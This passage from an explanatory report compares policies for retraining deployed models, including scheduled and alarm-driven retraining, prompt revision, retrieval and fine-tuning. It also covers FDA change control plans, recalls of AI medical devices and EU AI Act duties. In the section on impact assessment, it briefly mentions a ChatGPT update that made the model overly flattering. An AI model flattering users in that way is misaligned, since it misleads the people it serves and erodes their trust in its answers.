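The amount of past data probably explains much of this. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis had 25 past batches for choosing the interval, and on one stream their schedule went from retraining every second batch to every tenth as the cost of retraining rose. Regol and colleagues had seven past periods, and on the electricity data their fixed schedule retrained once whether α was 0.1 or 0.9. A schedule that doesn't change with the cost of retraining loses its main advantage over an alarm.

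The extra retrains triggered by the alarms in the 2023 study also improved accuracy. On data about forest types, ADWIN triggered 43 retrains and the model was right 80% of the time, while CARA's threshold version triggered 17 and the model was right 66% of the time. Which is better depends on how serious an error is.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each capped at 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for a model that stayed frozen between retrains.

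| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Drift back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Retrain when errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Retrain when ADWIN fires | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold often reacted to noise and used up most of its retrains before the drift began. ADWIN missed much of the gradual drift. The alarms did better when conditions kept switching back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

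The set-up favoured the schedule. The drift always began halfway through, when a schedule would still have about half its retrains left. In practice, an operator whose alarm had used up the budget could usually find money for one more retrain. Labels also arrived immediately. When the model made a small update after every case, all the policies, including never retraining, came within about a point of each other. Dasari used a simple linear model, so this may not hold for large neural networks.

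A retrain that takes too long can also disrupt the retraining schedule. When a retrain was due every 500 cases but training and installing the new model lasted 520 cases, every second retrain was skipped because the previous one was still in progress.

Sadeghian and colleagues found that the best time to retrain depends on how much retraining costs. Across 13 data streams, retraining every 2,700 cases ranked slightly ahead of retraining when the ADWIN drift detector raised an alarm, provided that each retrain cost no more than five wrong predictions. When a retrain cost as much as 200 wrong predictions, using the alarm ranked ahead. An operator can therefore start with a fixed schedule if retraining is cheap, but has more reason to wait for evidence of a decline if it is expensive.

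### What the calculation leaves out

The cost ratio is hard to set when errors injure people. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) acknowledges that cost-based methods are less useful when errors have diffuse or contested effects. Using an average cost per error also gives a needless sepsis alert the same weight as a missed case. The operator pays for retraining, but other people may suffer from the errors, so an operator that counts only its own losses will retrain too rarely.

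A hospital can sometimes avoid putting a price on an injury by calculating how much preventing one would have to be worth to justify the retrain. If a $20,000 retrain would prevent four missed sepsis cases, it is worth the money as long as preventing one is worth more than $5,000, and almost everyone would agree that it is. The calculation is less helpful when the retrain would prevent one missed case but cause 500 more false alarms, because people can reasonably disagree about that trade.

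The forecast also assumes that a new model will follow the trend of earlier ones, so it ignores the chance of a serious new fault. The operator can add the expected cost of such a fault to the cost of a retrain. If one retrain in 20 introduces a fault that costs $100,000 before a rollback, the expected cost of a retrain rises from $20,000 to $25,000, and the best interval in the payments example rises from 10 weeks to about 11. This works for ordinary faults but not for rare, disastrous ones, because nobody knows their probability.

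Right after a sudden change, there may be too little new data to train on. Sadeghian and colleagues wait to retrain until 70% of a 2,700-case training window has labels. When labels arrive 800 cases late, the earliest retrain comes about 2,690 cases after the change. Retraining sooner means either learning from very few examples or mixing in old ones that no longer apply. Dasari tested scheduled retraining on loan data, using a model that also updated after every case. Retraining on a small set of recent loans left the model slightly less accurate than never retraining it (70.2% against 71.5%).

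The old model may also have shaped the new data. Transfers that the payments company blocks may never get labels, like the lender's rejected applicants. A model trained on the remaining cases can repeat the old model's mistakes, and accuracy measured on the same cases won't reveal them. Letting through a small random sample of low-value suspicious transfers would provide the missing labels, but some of those transfers would be fraudulent. The method also assumes future data will be the same whichever model is in use, but fraudsters adapt to the model they face.

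### Retraining, new instructions or new documents

Instead of retraining a language model, operators can rewrite its instructions or use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Both options are cheaper than retraining.

*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) reports that each accepted revision of a forecasting system's instructions cost about $2, and a full round of revisions with a final evaluation cost $50 to $100. If the payments company could fix its drift for $100, then under the formula it would do so about every five days. But nearly all the improvement came from the first revision, and 8 to 13 further attempts at best matched it. The gains also looked two to three times larger on data used during the revisions than on held-out data, so the operator needs a separate test set for instructions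 too.

New instructions can only bring out abilities the model already has, while fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) can change those abilities. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends running the same tests on the model with new instructions and the fine-tuned model, then choosing between them on measured cost, quality and speed.

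For new facts, the choice is usually between retrieval and training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) compared them on questions about obscure facts. A 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 97% of the questions correctly when the software searched a clean index of single sentences. Training the facts into the model gave 82%, or 90% for a 4-billion-parameter model. When the index held longer chunks of text, as indexes in real services often do, retrieval found the right passage less often and accuracy fell to 41–74%, depending on the search method. Combining training with retrieval from the clean index gave 98–99%.

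Training a model on new facts can also damage its knowledge of old ones, though studies disagree about how much. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) found little forgetting when it trained models further on newer web data, and concluded that the quality of the data decides whether the training is worthwhile. In *When to Review* (2026), further training alone nearly tripled a 3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on facts it already knew, meaning it gave the correct words a much lower probability. Reviewing old material at intervals limited the rise to about 30%.

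Frequent small updates may be especially risky. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on 20 facts, one after another. For facts it had completely lost after training on repeated statements, 69% of the model's wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The model could still use facts supplied in the prompt, which favours retrieval for information that changes often.

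Retrieval and fine-tuning also incur costs at different times. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) points out that retrieval makes every prompt longer, while fine-tuning is paid for up front and may add hourly hosting fees. Suppose retrieval adds 750 tokens to each question, at $1 per million tokens, and fine-tuning costs $20,000. Leaving out hosting and the cost of the index, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after about 27 million questions. If the facts change every month and the model has to be fine-tuned again each time, the service would need that many questions a month for fine-tuning to be cheaper.

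## Rules for changing or withdrawing a deployed model: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

The maker of an AI medical device may need permission before changing its model, whereas the payments company can retrain whenever it calculates that retraining is worthwhile. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, US law generally requires the maker to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before releasing it. The FDA's review can catch a bad update, but in the meantime hospitals keep using the old version, with any faults the update would fix.

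Suppose (with invented figures) that a device for reading scans misses 20 tumours a month because of a known fault, and its maker has an update that corrects it. One such update in ten also introduces a new fault, which would make the device miss 50 tumours a month for the three months it takes someone to notice. Releasing the update at once would lead to 15 missed tumours on average (0.1 × 50 × 3). Waiting five months for a review that catches every bad update would mean at least 100. But if the known fault caused only 2 missed tumours a month, waiting would mean about 10, and the review would be worthwhile.

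A rule that treats every change alike will be too slow for some changes and about right for others. It also gives makers a reason to hold small improvements back and release them together, or to skip them.

In December 2022, Congress wrote the FDA's predetermined change control plan into law. In the plan, the maker describes its future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes later without applying again.

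### The three parts of a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition explains what should go into each. The guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose another approach that complies with the law.

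The description lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from new scanner models. The maker must also say how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

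The protocol covers data, retraining, testing and release. It states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift, and sets the pass mark in advance. Developers don't get access to the test data, which should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. If a new model fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker has to record it and drop the change.

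The maker may test again if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, say, someone loaded the wrong files, but repeated tests give a weak model more chances to pass by luck. The FDA therefore asks how the maker will prevent bias if it uses the same test data more than once.

Each new version has to be compared with both the previous version and the original. This guards against a gradual decline like the one across ChatGPT's updates.

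The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change alone, then of all the changes together. The combined assessment matters because changes that seem beneficial individually can cause harm together, as may have happened with the update that made ChatGPT overly flattering.

A maker that follows its plan records the change, updates the device's labelling and tells users. If the maker departs from the plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and may seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

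### A patient monitor, inside the plan and outside it

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still catching about as many unstable patients.

The plan defines "about as many" with a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of sensitivity that the maker will accept. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model catches 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 percentage points. In a test on 1,000 episodes, the original catches 900, including 25 that the new model misses, and the new model catches 895, including 20 that the original misses. The estimated loss is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The new model passes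 because the whole interval is within the margin.

With the same rates but only 200 episodes, the interval would run from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.4, and the model would fail. The maker has to show that a large loss is unlikely, so an update can't pass just because the test was too small to detect one.

If the new model passes and its false alarm rate has fallen significantly, the maker can release it without a new application.

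In the FDA's second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The maker needs to submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions. A doctor might also respond quite differently to a warning about a patient who still looks well.

The other examples draw the line in similar places:

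| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving results directly to patients |
| Feeding tube checker | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes | Using the same X-rays to look for collapsed lungs |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a group of patients with little earlier data | The same retraining, tested against a different standard of truth from the one in the plan |

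The ventilator case is the strictest. The maker's change was on its list, but the maker couldn't use the reference standard it had promised, so the permission no longer covered the change. This strictness makes sense because the choice of labels can matter a lot, as it did with the Epic sepsis model.

A plan permits updates but doesn't require them. The FDA states that a maker who decides against a planned change hasn't departed from the plan. The FDA only asks makers to consider whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version. A plan is least useful for unforeseen faults, because it may not include the changes needed to correct them.

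### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The best count of recalls of these devices after authorisation comes from Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a short study in JAMA Health Forum. They matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. As with Waymo's cars, a recall can mean correcting the product while it stays in use.

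Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with the AI. The study counts recalls of devices that contain AI, so it doesn't measure how often the model was at fault.

Lee and colleagues report that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for devices cleared through the same route in general. This figure is a little hard to interpret because one device can have many recalls, and many AI devices are too new to have had a late one. Their estimates of the time to a device's first recall are more reliable because they account for this. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, then about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Recalls are therefore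 more common early on, which is an argument for watching a new device most closely in its first year.

At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals are still using a faulty device, since the FDA may not have closed the file yet.

Almost all AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a prospective test on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that public companies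 sell far more units, so more people can notice a fault. Public companies accounted for 99% of the units recalled.

The study leaves out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls, so it misses any faults those updates fixed. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the figures.

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December. It wanted current, practical methods, including ways to identify and manage "performance drift" (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) lists the topics, which include what should trigger a response and what the response should be. The FDA traces the request to an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. The request creates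 no duties, and it suggests that the agency had no settled method to require.

### Correct, disable, withdraw or recall

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers many industries. Most of its duties fall on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as scoring people's creditworthiness, so the lender's model would usually count. Others are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, as many medical devices are.

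Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days for infrastructure disruption or widespread breaches. The first report can be incomplete.

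The provider must also investigate, but it has to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This could delay an urgent repair. Keeping a copy of the faulty version, its settings and its logs would help with both the repair and the investigation.

Article 20 is the part of the Act closest to the everyday decision to pause, retrain or update a model. A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider chooses which action to take. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, who can themselves order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

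Deployers have a simpler duty under Article 26. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create such a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. This rule might have required a hospital in Michigan's position in April 2020 to switch off its alerts.

The AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, if a system keeps learning after deployment, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's approach, except that the FDA reviews every plan. For most systems that are high-risk because of their use, the AI Act has the provider do the assessment itself, so the planned changes may get no outside review.

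### Which duties apply in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems a few days before it was due to apply. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, delays the three sections that define high-risk systems, set their technical requirements, and list the duties of providers and deployers.

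| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Correct, disable, withdraw or recall (Article 20) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Postponed to the same dates |
| Monitor after release (Article 72) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, with little practical effect yet |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | The same as for Article 72 |
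| Reassess after a substantial modification (Article 43) | The same as for Article 72 |

The last three duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. So although the postponement doesn't mention the parts of the Act that contain these duties, the most natural reading is that they don't apply to any system until those rules start. The Omnibus fits this reading, since it gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the first group of systems comes under the rules.

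Some related duties already apply. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. EU medical device law requires makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents, with deadlines much like those in Article 73. Robotaxis will remain mostly outside these articles even after 2028, because the Act leaves vehicles to separate legislation.

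Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly, at which point they all apply at once. A provider with an ageing model may therefore prefer to leave a fault alone or patch around it rather than redesign the system. This makes it important whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change, which the Omnibus's explanation of the exemption doesn't settle.

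### Too heavy, or too weak

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave more time.

The complaint about timing is well supported. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The first of these, on quality management, was not published until October 2026. The EU accepts that the delays made compliance harder than expected. Besides postponing rules, the Omnibus replaces a compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one and lets the Commission switch off requirements that other product laws already cover equally well.

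The monitoring requirement itself is harder to criticize as excessive. A company that doesn't measure how its system performs can't tell whether the system needs retraining, so a careful operator would do much of this work anyway. The requirement mainly adds documentation, which burdens small firms most.

The opposite criticism is that the authorities will hear about too few failures. The 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider learns of an incident, and a company with poor monitoring may never learn of a silent failure. Near misses also don't count as serious incidents. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses, so those events probably wouldn't have counted even if the Act covered robotaxis. A provider should find such events through its Article 72 monitoring, but it doesn't have to report them all to a regulator. Requiring a report of every near miss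 would overwhelm the authorities. It might be better to require regular totals of near misses and uses, so that outsiders could calculate a rate.

Neither the US rules nor the AI Act sets a general level of performance below which a provider has to take a model out of use. The pass marks in an FDA plan apply only to updates. If the patient monitor's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% because the patients have changed, the non-inferiority margin stops the maker from releasing a worse model but doesn't require it to switch off the present one. The FDA can attach performance requirements to a plan, and can require makers to give notice when a device doesn't work as intended. Under the AI Act, providers have to declare their system's accuracy, and a large fall below that figure could trigger Article 20, though the provider would be the first to judge whether it did.

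There is good reason not to write one number into law, because the right level depends on what doctors would do without the device and on how the maker measures performance. But a regulator could still require each maker to choose its own number in advance. The maker of the patient monitor, for example, could have staff review 200 episodes of instability a month and promise to pause the device if it caught fewer than 168 (84%). If the true sensitivity stayed at 90%, chance would cause a needless pause in only about 3% of years. If it fell to 80%, the rule would have about a 90% chance of triggering a pause in the first month.

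Lee and colleagues suggest going further, with clearances that expire unless the maker supplies new evidence that the device works. At present, a device stays on the market until somebody acts against it. The proposal would put the burden of proof on the maker, as California's freeway ban put it on Waymo.

Expiring clearances would create a lot of work. By the study's figures, about 14 devices go three years without a recall for every one that is recalled, and all of them would need new evidence. Some useful devices might disappear because their makers couldn't afford the studies. But a device without a recall may have faults that nobody has looked for. Regulators could limit the burden by applying the rule first to devices cleared without clinical validation, which the recall study found to be at higher risk.
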